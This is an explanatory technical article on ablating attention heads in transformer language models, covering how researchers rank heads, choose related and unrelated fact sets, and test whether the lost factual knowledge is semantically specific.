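# Ablating the Most Important Attention Heads in Language Models and Testing Whether the Knowledge Lost Is Semantically Specific

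## Attention heads, factual recall and what an ablation experiment asks

In an attention-head ablation experiment, a researcher switches off a few of a trained language model's attention heads, which are small components of the model, and measures how much worse it does on some task. Geneticists similarly disable a gene to learn what it does. In a common version of the experiment, the researcher finds the heads that matter most for recalling one kind of fact, such as which country a landmark is in, removes them, and checks whether the model gets worse at recalling only facts of that kind or other facts too.

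### What a head adds to the residual stream

Nearly all of today's language models are transformers. A transformer takes in text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary, and outputs a probability for every token in that vocabulary as the possible next one. It first turns each token into a vector, a list of a few thousand numbers. The vector then passes through a stack of layers, and each layer adds its output to the vector. The running total at a token's position is called the residual stream. GPT-2 XL, a 2019 OpenAI model used in much of this research, has 48 layers with 25 attention heads each, for a total of 1,200 heads.

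A layer makes two kinds of addition. Its attention heads work in parallel and copy and transform information from earlier tokens; nothing else in the model moves information between positions. Its feed-forward layer (papers usually write MLP) works on each position separately. Write r_l for the stream after layer l at one position, o_(l,h) for the output of head h there, and f_l for the feed-forward output. Then

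r_l = r_(l−1) + Σ_h o_(l,h) + f_l

A single head's output at position t also has a short formula, which Popovič and Färber (2026), in *Tracing Relational Knowledge Recall in Large Language Models*, give in essentially this form:

o_h(t) = W_(O,h) · Σ_j A_h(t,j) · v_h(j)

At position t, attention head h computes a value vector v_h(j) from the residual stream at each position j up to and including t, and an attention weight A_h(t,j) that sets how much of that vector to take. The weights sum to one, so the result is a weighted average. W_(O,h), the head's slice of the output projection, then maps this average to the full width of the stream. Textbooks usually present the output projection as one matrix applied to the concatenated outputs of all the heads in a layer, which is equivalent to applying each head's slice separately and adding the results. The experiment depends on this equivalence,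 because it lets a researcher delete or replace one head's term without changing the other heads in the layer.

Later layers are affected because they take the altered stream as their input. Ablating a head in layer 16 therefore removes its direct contribution to the final result and also changes what later components compute. Some of those components may compensate for part of the loss, an effect known as self-repair.

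### How to test one fact

Take the prompt "The capital of France is". Researchers call France the subject, capital-of the relation, and Paris the attribute or object. At the last token the model computes a score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary, and a function called the softmax turns the scores z into probabilities:

p(Paris) = exp(z_Paris) / Σ_v exp(z_v)

Many experiments use the natural logarithm of this number, the log-probability. It is zero when the model gives Paris all the probability and falls without limit as Paris becomes less likely. A drop from 0.8 to 0.4 costs 0.69 in log-probability, and so does a drop from 0.08 to 0.04, because both are halvings. On the plain probability scale the first drop looks ten times as large. So the choice of scale can decide which of two sets of facts seems to have suffered more, and that comparison is the point of the experiment. (The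 "loss" in many papers is the log-probability with its sign flipped.)

Taking the logarithm of the formula also shows how heads help:

ln p(Paris) = z_Paris − ln Σ_v exp(z_v)

A head that raises the score of Paris alone helps the model answer Paris. A head that raises the scores of Paris, Rome and Madrid equally also helps, because it lifts all three above the thousands of tokens that are not capitals, but it does not help the model choose between Paris and Rome.

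### From subject to attribute

The usual account of how a model recalls a fact dates from 2023, when Geva, Bastings and colleagues published *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*. They tested GPT-2 XL and the 6-billion-parameter GPT-J on about 1,200 prompts per model that the model already completed correctly. They stopped the last token from attending to chosen earlier tokens, over a window of several layers at a time, and measured the change in the probability of the answer. Blocking attention to the subject in the middle and upper layers cut that probability by up to 60%, while blocking attention to the remaining words in earlier layers cut it by 35% to 45%. So information about the relation reaches the last token before the critical information about the subject does.

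To see what information the subject's last token carries by then, they converted the stream at that position into a ranking of vocabulary tokens and counted how many of the top 50 appeared in Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject. The share rose to nearly half. For "Iron Man", the list included Marvel, Stark and armor. Zeroing the output of ten consecutive early feed-forward layers at that position reduced the share by about 88%, while zeroing attention instead reduced it by less than 30%. So early feed-forward layers add information about the subject to its representation before the model has selected the attribute needed to complete the prompt.

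Later attention heads extract the answer. In 68.2% of the GPT-2 XL prompts, the combined output of the heads in at least one layer already had the eventual answer as its top token, against 31.3% for the feed-forward layers. This is more than copying, since the answer ranked about 1,000th on average in the subject's representation. In 30.2% of these extractions (39.3% in GPT-J), Geva and colleagues also found a head whose weights linked the subject to the attribute, which suggests that heads do more than move information. In GPT-2 XL, these links were spread across 150 heads.

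Google DeepMind's interpretability team traced how the model Pythia 2.8B recalls one narrow set of facts, namely which of three sports each of 1,500 athletes plays. Feed-forward layers 2 to 6 mostly performed the look-up, and a handful of later heads extracted the result, chiefly head 20 of layer 16. When the team replaced everything from layer 16 onwards with a simple linear readout built from that head's weights, accuracy fell from 100% to 98%. Much of the effect of the next five most important heads came from this head's output. Someone who ranks heads and removes the top six could therefore easily mistake their linked effects for six separate contributions.

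Later work has supported the general account but revised some details. *Paths Not Taken* (2025) repeated the blocking test and found that subject and relation information reached the last token in layers 10 to 20 for both English and non-English prompts. In *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025) compared 17 models. They confirmed the role of early feed-forward layers in the GPT family and most Llama models, but found that early attention layers contributed more in models built on Alibaba's Qwen. Even that finding depended on the method. In a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, feeding corrupted activations into the attention layer that seemed most important reduced the measured effect by only 8%, whereas zeroing attention over five layers at once did substantial damage. Choe and colleagues suspect that information bypasses a single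 blocked layer through other paths. If they are right, a small effect from an ablation is weak evidence that the component does little.

A more basic challenge is about where a model stores facts. Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2026), in *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers*, trained small transformers on artificial facts and found that the vector for each subject came to hold a blend of all its attributes, while the feed-forward layer only selected among them according to the relation. When they froze that layer and supplied suitable subject vectors for an entirely new set of facts, recall still worked without retraining. They also proved that a network with no feed-forward layer can do the same job, using as many attention heads as there are relations. Their evidence from large pretrained models is preliminary, so it is plausible but not established that those models work this way.

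### Subject heads, relation heads and mixed heads

A single head is not very exact in what it picks out, according to Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2023) in *Summing Up The Facts*. They studied Pythia 2.8B on 106 prompts covering ten relations. Because head outputs are summed and the step from the residual stream to the logits is close to linear, they could calculate how much each head added directly to each token's score, and how much of that came from attending to the subject versus the relation. For a given relation, they labelled a head a subject head if attending to the subject contributed more than ten times as much towards the correct answer as attending to the relation did, a relation head if the reverse was true, and a mixed head otherwise.

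On the prompt "The Colosseum is in the country of", subject heads raise the scores of Italy, Rome and other words associated with the Colosseum. Relation heads raise the scores of Italy, Spain and many other countries. Because both kinds of head raise Italy, it ends up with the highest score. Of the ten heads with the largest direct contributions on each prompt, 37% were subject heads, 33% were relation heads and 30% were mixed. The feed-forward layers at the last token behaved somewhat like relation heads, favouring a whole class of answers.

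Subject heads keep doing this even when the prompt is about something else. One of them still raises "basketball" when the prompt is about which country Michael Jordan is from. The division between subject heads and relation heads therefore looks mechanical, and some theory supports it. *Understanding Contextual Recall in Transformers* (2026) constructs a one-layer, attention-only model in which a relation head raises every attribute of the right type and a subject head filters out those that belong to other subjects. This shows that such an arrangement can work, but finding out whether a large model uses it requires experiments.

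In the larger Pythia 6.9B, however, Chughtai and colleagues found that relation heads often favoured the correct answer, apparently because information about the subject had already reached the relation's tokens. They also found only a handful of subject heads whose attention depended on the relation in an interpretable way, whereas Niwa, Kaneko and Inui (2026), in *Tracing How Language Models Integrate Temporal Anchors into Factual Recall*, found that the relation had a strong influence. In four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, with prompts such as "In 2010, Cristiano Ronaldo played for", changing the relation altered which heads attended to the subject far more than changing the year did. Niwa, Kaneko and Inui then took the 10% of heads most sensitive to the relation, deleted only what those heads extracted from the subject, and found on held-out prompts that the heads do support the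 correct answer. The models and prompts differ too much for the two studies to contradict each other directly, but the clean split between subject heads and relation heads may well be partly a feature of one smallish model.

Relations also seem to differ in how many heads they involve. Popovič and Färber trained simple classifiers to recognise the relation from the outputs of individual heads. The classifiers were more precise for relations whose signal was concentrated in a few heads than for those whose signal was spread over many. They point out that this concentration is a property of the classifier and may not carry over to the model's own computation. If it does, removing ten heads will impair recall of some relations much more than others.

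### What losing each kind of head should do

The division yields two predictions. Relation heads for countries make country names more likely outputs whatever the subject, so ablating them should impair recall of countries for all subjects, including the Colosseum and Machu Picchu, but not recall of athletes' sports. Subject heads make a subject's attributes more likely outputs whatever the relation, so ablating them should impair recall of many facts about some subjects and spare other subjects.

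The data from Chughtai and colleagues only partly fit the two predictions. Most of their subject heads extract one narrow category from any subject that has it. Head 9 of layer 21 extracts the sport for Michael Jordan, David Beckham and Roger Federer, so removing it would look just like losing a relation. Head 17 of layer 22 extracts basketball and apparently no other sport. Only broader subject heads, such as one that extracts countries together with their currencies and cities, fit the simple prediction. Some relation heads also depart from the prediction because they serve several relations. Head 31 of layer 13 matters for both sports and countries, so removing it could damage two otherwise unrelated sets of facts.

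They also ablated each kind of head, cutting only its direct path to the output to avoid self-repair. Ablating the relation heads raised the loss on country prompts by 710% from a baseline of 0.51, which means the typical probability of the right answer fell from about 60% to under 2%. On prompts about the main nutrient in a food, ablating the relation heads raised the loss by only 11%, while ablating the subject heads raised it by 191%. Each loss was measured on the same relation used to classify the heads, so these results show that the heads matter for that relation, but not whether ablating them damaged anything else.

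### The experiment and its three questions

In the full experiment, a researcher chooses target facts that the model recalls, such as the capitals of twenty countries, and gives every head an importance score for them. The researcher then ablates the k heads with the highest scores, the top-k heads, by replacing their outputs with zeros or with an average. The next step is to measure the fall in log-probability on related facts not used in the ranking (other capitals, or other facts about the same countries) and on unrelated facts, such as athletes' sports. A random-head control repeats the measurement with the same number of heads drawn at random. The specificity contrast is the fall on related facts minus the fall on unrelated facts, each corrected by that control. *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026) applies the ranking, ablation and control to reasoning instead of facts. It zeroes the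 top-k heads for every k up to half the heads in the model and compares each result with five random draws that exclude the selected heads.

Ablating a high-scoring head may not remove the intended knowledge. The head may only pass on another head's output, and removing its contribution from the residual stream may disrupt later layers for reasons unrelated to capital cities.

The loss may not be semantically specific. The selected heads might carry any fact to the last token, in which case ablating them would also impair recall of the sports facts. Or recall of the related facts might fall further only because the model recalled them less strongly before the ablation.

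A specific loss leaves open whether the heads are a module, in any of the several senses of that word. In the network of Ravfogel and colleagues, which has a head for every relation and no feed-forward layer, removing the head for capitals should stop the network from recalling capitals without affecting other relations. That loss would be highly specific, but every capital would still be stored in the vector for its country.

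## Choosing the related and unrelated facts

The specificity contrast compares the damage to knowledge of related and unrelated facts, so its meaning depends on how the researcher chooses the two sets. "Related" has at least five senses, and the same ablation can look specific under one and broad under another.

### Five senses of "related"

For the target fact "The Eiffel Tower is in Paris", a fact with the same subject could be which metal the tower is made of. If ablating the heads also impairs the model's recall of that fact, the heads probably carry information about the tower in general.

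A fact with the same relation gives the location of a different landmark, for example that the Colosseum is in Rome. If ablating the heads damages the model's recall of this fact, that suggests the heads help to locate landmarks in general.

The fact that the capital of France is Paris has the same answer as the target fact. If ablating the heads impairs recall of this fact but not the one about the Colosseum, the heads may simply make the model more likely to output "Paris", which has little to do with landmarks.

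A fact from the same domain, such as the Taj Mahal being a tomb, shares only its topic with the target fact. If ablating the heads impaired recall of facts like this, it would support the broadest claim, that the heads are involved in knowledge of famous buildings.

The fifth sense is nearness in an embedding space. The researcher turns every fact into a vector, using a text encoder or the model's own activations, and counts the facts whose vectors are closest to the target's as related. This mixes the other four senses. "The Louvre is in Paris" will probably lie close to the target, but so may "The Eiffel Tower is not in Paris", because it has almost the same words.

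Qin, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Why Does New Knowledge Create Messy Ripple Effects in LLMs?*, ran into a similar problem with a different measure. They compare two facts by their gradients, which show how changing each weight would change the probability of the answer:

GradSim(x, y) = cos(∇P(a_x | q_x), ∇P(a_y | q_y))

Here q is the prompt and a is the answer. Qin and colleagues found that an edit to one fact carried over more to another when the two facts had more similar gradients, with correlations as high as 0.85. But a fact and its negation also had very similar gradients. After an edit that made Leonardo DiCaprio a Syrian citizen, the models also answered "Syria" when asked where he is *not* a citizen. They found no significant correlation for facts that the edit should not have changed.

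A claim of semantic specificity requires a measure of relatedness from outside the model. If two facts rely on the same weights, ablating those weights should impair the model's recall of both, whatever the facts mean. A researcher who uses the model's internals to decide which facts are related, and then finds that ablation impairs recall of related facts together, has therefore learned little about meaning, because the reasoning is circular.

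### Existing sets of facts

In *Locating and Editing Factual Knowledge in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) built CounterFact, a dataset of 21,919 records for testing whether a researcher can change one fact in a model without changing others. One record changes the Eiffel Tower's location from Paris to Rome. Its neighbourhood prompts test whether the model still gives the correct city for other subjects in Paris, such as the Louvre. They found these subjects by querying Wikidata, a public database of facts, and sampled ten per record. They chose related subjects over random ones because they expected subjects with a shared attribute to lie close together inside the model, where an edit to one is most likely to affect the others.

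Neighbourhood facts share both the relation and the answer with the target fact. They should survive an editing experiment. In an ablation experiment they would serve as related facts, but the double overlap makes their loss hard to interpret. If the model forgets where the Louvre is, the ablated heads may help locate landmarks or may just raise the probability of "Paris". Adding a fact that shares only the relation (where the Colosseum is) and one that shares only the answer (the capital of France) separates the two explanations. The model also has to know the facts before ablation. Before any edit, GPT-2 XL gave the true answer a higher probability than the false one on only 78.1% of neighbourhood prompts.

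Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, looked instead at facts that an edit ought to change, along with some that it ought to leave alone. Their dataset, RippleEdits, covers 54 relations and has six kinds of test, all within two steps of the edited fact. Suppose the edit gives the musician Prince a new sibling. The tests ask whether:

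- the new sibling now has Prince as a sibling;
- the model can name the profession of Prince's sibling;
- it can name the sibling of the founder of Paisley Park Records, who is Prince;
- the edit holds under his full name, Prince Rogers Nelson;
- his existing siblings remain;
- his mother stays the same.

An ablation adds no new fact, but the list still helps sort related facts. The prompt with Prince's full name expresses the target fact in other words, so a model that loses the target should fail on this prompt too. The two chained questions depend on the target, so the model should also fail on them unless it has another way to reach the answer. The question about his mother shares only the subject with the target, so it tests whether the damage extends to all facts about Prince.

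The measured damage depends heavily on which related facts are tested. ROME, the editing method of Meng and colleagues, lowered GPT-2 XL's neighbourhood score only from 78.1% to 74.1%. But after ROME edits, the model correctly answered only 37.6% of the RippleEdits questions about other relations of the same subject, all of which it had answered correctly before. Some of that gap comes from the scoring, since Cohen and colleagues required the model to write out the answer, but ROME still seems to have damaged these facts much more than the neighbourhood facts.

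Cohen and colleagues did not test distant facts, such as whether an edit to the capital of France changes the population of Poland. They point out that it is hard to decide automatically which facts an edit should leave alone. Newer datasets, mostly for unlearning (training a model to lose chosen knowledge), reach somewhat further:

- *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2025) selects 200 target facts per model from YAGO3-10, a database with 37 relations, and collects supporting facts up to three links away.
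- *GONE* (2026) also goes up to three links, with facts from Wikidata and from ConceptNet, a database of everyday associations such as what a thing is used for. ConceptNet questions often have several valid answers, so a fall in the probability of one may only mean that the model now prefers another.
- *Auditing Forgetting in Limited Memory Language Models* (2026) adds near-misses to a store of facts that a model consults. One keeps the subject and changes the answer (the largest city of the United States is New York City). Another reaches the original answer through a reworded subject (the seat of the government of the United States is Washington, D.C.). The second is a warning for anyone collecting same-answer facts, because it is close to a paraphrase of the target.

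This literature defines related facts loosely. In *Standard vs. Modular Sampling*, Bushipaka et al. (2025) include facts about the answer among the "direct neighbours" of a target fact. For example, if the target is that Benedetto Varchi was born in Florence, information about Florence counts. Other Italian historians of his time are more indirect neighbours, and they consider such links difficult to establish without looking at the model's activations and training data.

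### Knowledge-critical subnetworks

In *Discovering Knowledge-Critical Subnetworks in Pretrained Language Models*, Bayazit, Foroutan and colleagues (2024) test the model on target facts that it should lose, control facts that it should keep, and ordinary text on which it should still work. They remove individual weights rather than attention heads, so their results show what a much finer intervention can do.

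For each weight in the upper half of GPT-2's layers, they train a mask value that decides whether to keep the weight or set it to zero. The training minimises

L = 1.5 · L_suppress + L_facts + L_text + λ · L_sparsity

L_suppress pushes the model's predictions on target facts towards giving every token in the vocabulary equal probability. L_facts and L_text penalise changes from the original model's predictions on control facts and ordinary text, respectively. L_sparsity, whose coefficient λ rises from 2 to 3 during training, keeps the number of removed weights small. The removed weights form the knowledge-critical subnetwork.

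Seven of the target sets come from WordNet, a database of word meanings, and contain 11 to 19 facts each, all of the form "a chart is a map". The other three come from ConceptNet and contain 36 to 40 facts each. Bayazit and colleagues built each set by following up to three links outwards from one concept, such as fruit. For WordNet, they trained on 9,751 control facts and tested on 50 others. For ConceptNet, they trained on 5,455 and tested on 606 others. No control fact shares an entity with any target set, and every answer is a single token. The ordinary text comes from Wikipedia.

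The results for GPT-2 small are in perplexity, the exponential of the average negative log-probability, so higher means worse. The random rows show results after removing the same number of weights or neurons from each part of the network.

| | Target facts | Control facts | Ordinary text |
|---|---|---|---|
| **WordNet, before removal** | 162.4 | 73.2 | 37.7 |
| Trained weight mask | +590.9 | −0.2 | +0.5 |
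| Random weights | +24.3 | +14.6 | +2.2 |
| Trained neuron mask | +715.9 | +22.2 | +4.1 |
| Random neurons | +23.8 | +8.3 | +8.3 |
| **ConceptNet, before removal** | 429.0 | 172.3 | 37.7 |
| Trained weight mask | +636.4 | +2.8 | +0.2 |
| Random weights | +21.0 | +14.6 | +1.5 |
| Trained neuron mask | +22,422.0 | +71.9 | +5.4 |
| Random neurons | +110.7 | +70.4 | +11.2 |

The weight masks remove only about 1% of the weights in those layers and leave the control facts nearly untouched. The effect is less dramatic in log-probability, where the WordNet target facts lose 1.1 on average, which cuts the typical probability of the right answer to about a third of its original value. Masks over whole neurons are less selective, and on WordNet they hurt the control facts more than masking random neurons does. Because a head is a far larger unit than a neuron, this suggests that head ablation may also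 be unselective, though these results don't test it.

The weight masks also worked in larger models. They raised perplexity on the target facts by 256 in GPT-2 medium, 5,780 in GPT-2 large and 536 in GPT-2 XL, while perplexity on control facts rose by about 3 on average. The pattern held for three WordNet sets with 20 new phrasings. Bayazit and colleagues then trained GPT-2 small, with and without the mask, to answer commonsense questions. On 363 questions that relied on removed facts, the masked model's accuracy was 14.4 points lower when they trained only the answer layer and 3.6 points lower when they trained the whole model.

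It is less clear how much this reveals about how knowledge is organised, because the training objective rewards specificity. Without the L_facts term, target perplexity rose by 21,141 and control perplexity by 1,698. The experiment therefore shows that a selective set of weights exists, but not that ranking components by importance would find one. The set is also not unique, since masks trained for the same facts from different random starting points shared only 3% to 4% of their weights. Removing the weights selected by three such masks together raised target perplexity by 1,984 and control perplexity by 45. Within the attention layers, the removed weights clustered in certain heads, especially head 10 of layer 7 and heads 1 and 9 of layer 12, but the masks did not switch off any head completely.

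Bayazit and colleagues also excluded every entity shared with the targeted facts from the control facts, so they didn't test the closely related facts most likely to be damaged. The control facts' survival does show that the loss doesn't extend to the whole relation, since all WordNet facts share the relation "is a kind of".

### What the two sets must have in common

Ideally, related and unrelated facts differ in relatedness and in nothing else that affects the size of the loss. Five properties need particular care.

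Facts with a low baseline log-probability may fall further under any damage. Bayazit and colleagues removed a random 1.6% of weights in tests on two WordNet sets. Perplexity rose by 5.8 from 51.9 on the set about buildings, and by 33.9 from 109.7 on the set about change. The loss in log-probability was more than twice as large on the second set. If the selected heads had been as unspecific as these random weights, and "change" had been the related set, the result would have looked like a specific loss.

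If the related facts have longer answers than the unrelated ones, uniform damage can look specific to the related facts. An answer's log-probability is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities. If an ablation lowers each token's log-probability by 0.2, related facts with three-token answers lose 0.6 and unrelated facts with one-token answers lose 0.2, so the related facts appear three times as damaged. Averaging over tokens only partly fixes this, because the last part of "Rio de Janeiro" is easy to predict from the first. Single-token answers avoid the problem.

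**Answer type.** If the related answers are cities and the unrelated answers are sports, ablating heads that raise the probability of all place names will produce a large contrast. The researcher may then conclude that the model has lost knowledge of landmarks, even though it would do just as badly on company headquarters. The number of plausible answers matters too. If a model forgets which of three sports an athlete plays and guesses evenly among them, the correct answer has a probability of one third, so its log-probability falls by at most about 1.1 from near certainty. With a hundred possible cities, the same total loss of knowledge lowers it by about 4.6.

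If every related prompt ends in "is in the city of" and no unrelated prompt does, ablating a head that responds to those words lowers scores across the whole related set. Neighbourhood prompts carry this risk because Meng and colleagues draw the templates for them from one pool per relation. Rewording both sets helps, but the researcher then has to measure the baselines again because they can change with the wording. In Bayazit and colleagues' phrasing test, the original model's perplexity on target facts averaged 3,231, compared with 96 to 211 for the phrasings used in training.

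**Related and unrelated subjects should occur about equally often in training text.** GPT-2 XL could answer 71% of the RippleEdits questions about popular subjects and 33% of those about random ones, so a related set of Paris landmarks and an unrelated set of minor athletes would differ greatly in familiarity. The effect of familiarity on damage is hard to predict. *What the "Spotless" Mind Remembers* (2025) reports that facts with many strong connections to other facts are easier to recall (correlations of 0.39 to 0.51). They remained easier to recall after one unlearning method but became harder to recall after another (−0.14 to −0.25). A researcher who doesn't know which pattern head ablation follows has to match the sets beforehand, because they can't correct for the difference afterwards.

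Counting every mention of the subject is safer than counting only the sentences that contain both the subject and the answer. *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions* (2026) removed only those sentences from Persian training text, and the model still scored 39.9 on a test of the facts, compared with 25.8 when all text about the subjects was removed. Where the training text is not public, Wikipedia page views are a rough substitute for these counts.

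An unrelated set matched too closely to the target, with city answers, the same final words and equally famous subjects, starts to resemble the related set. A reasonable compromise is to use two unrelated sets, one with the same answer type and wording as the target and one without. If accuracy after ablation stays high only on the second set, the heads probably process place names or a particular phrase.

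### Several steps of distance

With only two groups of facts, any one mismatch between them can produce the difference in damage. With four or five groups at increasing semantic distance, a mismatch could produce a steady decline in damage only if it grew with distance. The intermediate groups also show where the damage stops, which a comparison of Paris landmarks with athletes can't show.

*RippleBench* (2025) expresses this as a function that gives, for each distance from the target concept, the average change in the model's knowledge of all concepts at that distance. Distance can be similarity between embeddings, the number of links in a knowledge graph, or rank in a search for the target. *PreUnlearn* (2026) uses three layers around the facts to be unlearned and finds that damage falls with each step outward for every combination of model and unlearning algorithm. *What Should LLMs Forget*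 (2026) finds more damage to facts that lie closer to the unlearned ones in the model's representation space. These studies retrained weights, so a similar decline in damage with distance after head ablation is only a hypothesis.

*PreUnlearn* also gives a reason not to rely on one target set. For one algorithm on Llama-3.1-8B, the damage varied by a factor of 2.15 across 100 sets of facts to be unlearned, and some domains were more vulnerable than others whatever the model was unlearning.

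Links in a knowledge graph are easy to count, but the count is a poor measure of how close two facts are in meaning. In the part of RippleEdits with recent facts, an average of 18,634 Wikipedia pages link to each answer's page, so two links through an answer can connect facts that have little in common. No single scale can show whether sharing a subject makes two facts closer than sharing a relation does, so the groups of facts should also vary one shared feature at a time.

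### Discovery facts and held-out facts

A researcher should split each set of facts before ranking any heads. The need is clearest for the target facts. Some heads make the top k because they happen to matter for the particular facts used in the ranking, so the loss on those facts overstates the loss on others of the same kind.

Bayazit and colleagues measured the loss of target facts on the same facts they had used to train the mask, but they also split the 363 commonsense questions into two random halves and trained a mask on the facts behind each half. When they then trained only the answer layer, the first half's mask lowered accuracy by 15.1 points on its own questions and by 7.0 on the other half, where a random mask lowered it by 8.0. The second half's mask did affect the other half, lowering accuracy there by 7.3 points, compared with 2.3 for a random mask. Some of the loss was therefore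 specific to the individual facts rather than to a wider body of knowledge.

Related facts need a discovery part because the researcher uses them to settle the wording and k, the number of heads to remove. If the researcher chooses the k that gives the largest contrast and reports that contrast on the same facts, it will be exaggerated. Unrelated facts need a discovery part for the same reason. If the ranking also favours heads that matter for the target facts and not for the unrelated ones, the unrelated facts used in the ranking will survive partly because the researcher chose heads that matter little for them. A discovery part for the unrelated facts also lets the researcher run the reverse experiment, ranking heads for those facts and testing whether the target facts survive.

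The split should separate subjects, not just prompts. Otherwise, a rewording of a discovery fact can end up among the held-out facts. The table shows one possible design, using facts about landmarks in Paris. It has no row for embedding distance because the researcher can calculate that for every fact in the table.

| Set | Discovery example | Held-out example | Shared with the target facts |
|---|---|---|---|
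| Target | The Eiffel Tower is in the city of → Paris | Notre-Dame Cathedral is in the city of → Paris | Relation, answer and domain |
| Same subject | The Eiffel Tower is built of → iron | Notre-Dame Cathedral is built of → stone | Subject and domain |
| Same relation | The Colosseum is in the city of → Rome | The Brandenburg Gate is in the city of → Berlin | Relation and domain |
| Same answer | The capital of France is → Paris | Édith Piaf was born in the city of → Paris | Answer |
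| Same domain | The Taj Mahal was built as a → tomb | The Colosseum was built as an → amphitheatre | Domain |
| Unrelated, same answer type | Nintendo has its headquarters in the city of → Kyoto | Siemens has its headquarters in the city of → Munich | Answer type and final words only |
| Unrelated, other answer type | LeBron James plays the sport of → basketball | Roger Federer plays the sport of → tennis | Nothing |

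## Ranking the attention heads

GPT-2 XL's 1,200 attention heads form more than 10^24 different sets of ten, so a researcher can't test every set to find the one whose removal does the most damage. Instead, the researcher gives each head an importance score, calculated on the discovery part of the target facts. There are several ways to calculate these scores, and they often pick out different heads.

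### Removing one head at a time

The simplest score is the average fall in the log-probability of the right answer when one head's output is zero:

I(h) = mean over target facts of [ln p(answer) − ln p(answer, with o_h = 0)]

Removing a head that scores 0.69 halves the typical probability of the answer. In *Where Do LLMs Retrieve Network Information?*, Kadir, Hossain and colleagues (2026) used this score, computed on the answer's first token, to screen every candidate head in five models. The models had to copy a domain name or an IP address from a record in the prompt. This is retrieval from text rather than recall of a fact, but the procedure is the same for both.

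Ablating each head separately takes one forward pass per head per prompt, or 120,000 passes for 100 facts in GPT-2 XL. An easy mistake in the code is to zero channels of the attention layer's final output, where the output projection has already mixed all the heads together. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (2026) compared this mistake with the correct procedure on a copying task in GPT-2 small. The two sets of scores had a correlation of only 0.057, and their top five heads had none in common.

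Log-probability also understates damage when the model gives the right answer a probability near 1. Suppose the right answer leads its only serious competitor by 12 logits, and removing a head cuts the lead to 9. The log-probability falls by only about 0.0001, although the head supplied a quarter of the lead. Ranking heads by how much their removal reduces the difference between the two logits avoids this problem.

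A larger problem is redundancy. Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019), in *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*, removed heads one at a time from an English-to-French translation model. Of the 96 self-attention heads in its encoder, only eight significantly changed translation quality when removed, and removing four of those eight improved it. They called the others "redundant given the rest of the model", so a head whose removal has little effect may still do a lot of work that another head also does.

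### Two heads that each suffice

Suppose heads A and B can each supply the fact that the Colosseum is in Italy, and a third head, C, makes a small separate contribution.

| Heads removed | ln p(Italy) | Probability of Italy |
|---|---|---|
| None | −0.1 | 90% |
| A | −0.1 | 90% |
| B | −0.1 | 90% |
| C | −0.4 | 67% |
| A and C | −0.4 | 67% |
| A and B | −4.1 | 2% |

Removing heads one at a time gives A and B a score of zero and C a score of 0.3. A researcher who then ablates the top one or two heads will see a modest loss and may conclude that the fact is spread thinly over the whole model, when two heads carry nearly all of it.

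This can happen in two ways. Both heads may always write the answer into the residual stream, with either contribution being enough. Or B may be a dormant backup that contributes only when A is missing, which is self-repair. Some of the other scores can detect the pair in the first case, but the second is harder to detect.

### Gradient scores

Michel and colleagues also introduced a much cheaper score. They multiplied each head's output by a gate ξ_h, which is 1 normally and 0 when the head is off, and asked how steeply the loss L changes as the gate moves:

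I(h) = mean of |∂L/∂ξ_h| = mean of |o_h · ∂L/∂o_h|

One forward and one backward pass per example give the scores of all heads. Michel and colleagues wanted smaller models, so they removed the heads with the *lowest* scores. They could remove about 20% of the heads from the translation model and 40% from BERT, which they had trained to classify sentence pairs, without noticeably hurting performance. The gradient ordering even worked better than the one-at-a-time ordering. *Rethinking the Role of Scale for In-Context Learning* (2022) adapted the score to models that predict the next token, and *Importance Scoring of Transformer Attention Heads in Learning Tabular Data* (2026) still uses it.

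The absolute value is a drawback for ranking heads by knowledge, because a head that pushes against the right answer scores as highly as one that supports it, even though removing the opposing head would improve recall. *Reallocating Attention Across Layers to Reduce Multimodal Hallucination* (2025) keeps the gradient's sign, so a negative gradient marks a supportive head.

Keeping the sign doesn't fix the other limitation. The gradient is the slope measured with the head fully on, while ablation moves the gate all the way to zero. *Entropy Meets Importance* (2025) derives an upper limit on the damage from removing heads, and that limit includes a quadratic term missing from the score. In the toy case, the slope is zero for both A and B because turning either one down slightly changes nothing.

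### Direct logit attribution

Because head outputs add up in the residual stream, a researcher can calculate how much each head pushes the final scores towards the answer. Let u_v be the row of the model's output matrix that turns the stream into the logit of token v. At the last position,

D(h) = (u_Paris − u_Rome) · o_h

One forward pass per prompt is enough to score every head. The model rescales the residual stream before computing its output scores, and researchers usually hold that rescaling fixed. Subtracting the rival answer's score cancels the contribution of heads that raise the scores of all capitals equally. The sign of the result shows whether a head raises the correct answer's score relative to the rival's or lowers it. *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022), which studied how GPT-2 small completes a sentence with the right person's name, found heads that raise the score of that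 name and others that lower it.

The formula covers only a head's direct path to the output, so it gives little or no credit to a head that passes the answer on to later heads, and credits those later heads instead. *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* (2023) studied multiple-choice answering in the language model Chinchilla and found one component that had most of its effect through later heads that output the correct letter. *Successor Heads* (2023) found that heads that take an item in a series to the next one, such as Monday to Tuesday, had their largest effect through the direct path. Nobody can tell in advance which pattern a given fact will follow.

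Gema, Alex and Minervini (2026), in *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads*, refined this method for questions about one relevant sentence buried in a long text. They scored each head by its total contribution to the answer's logit from the relevant sentence, minus its contribution from the rest of the text, scaled to the sentence's length. When they ablated the top 50 heads in the 8-billion-parameter model Qwen3-8B, a measure of overlap with the correct answer fell from 0.401 to 0.000, whereas ablating random heads never lowered it below 0.358.

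This result is somewhat circular, since removing heads chosen for raising the answer's logit is bound to lower that logit. Gema and colleagues therefore also ablated the heads with the most negative scores, whose contributions they expected to come mainly from the irrelevant text, and performance stayed near its baseline. This evidence is useful but not conclusive, because a head can also score negatively by using the relevant sentence to lower the answer's logit. Only two of their top ten heads in Qwen3-8B, and three in Gemma-3-12B, were also in the top ten from activation patching. They recommend interpreting the top-k heads as important collectively rather than individually.

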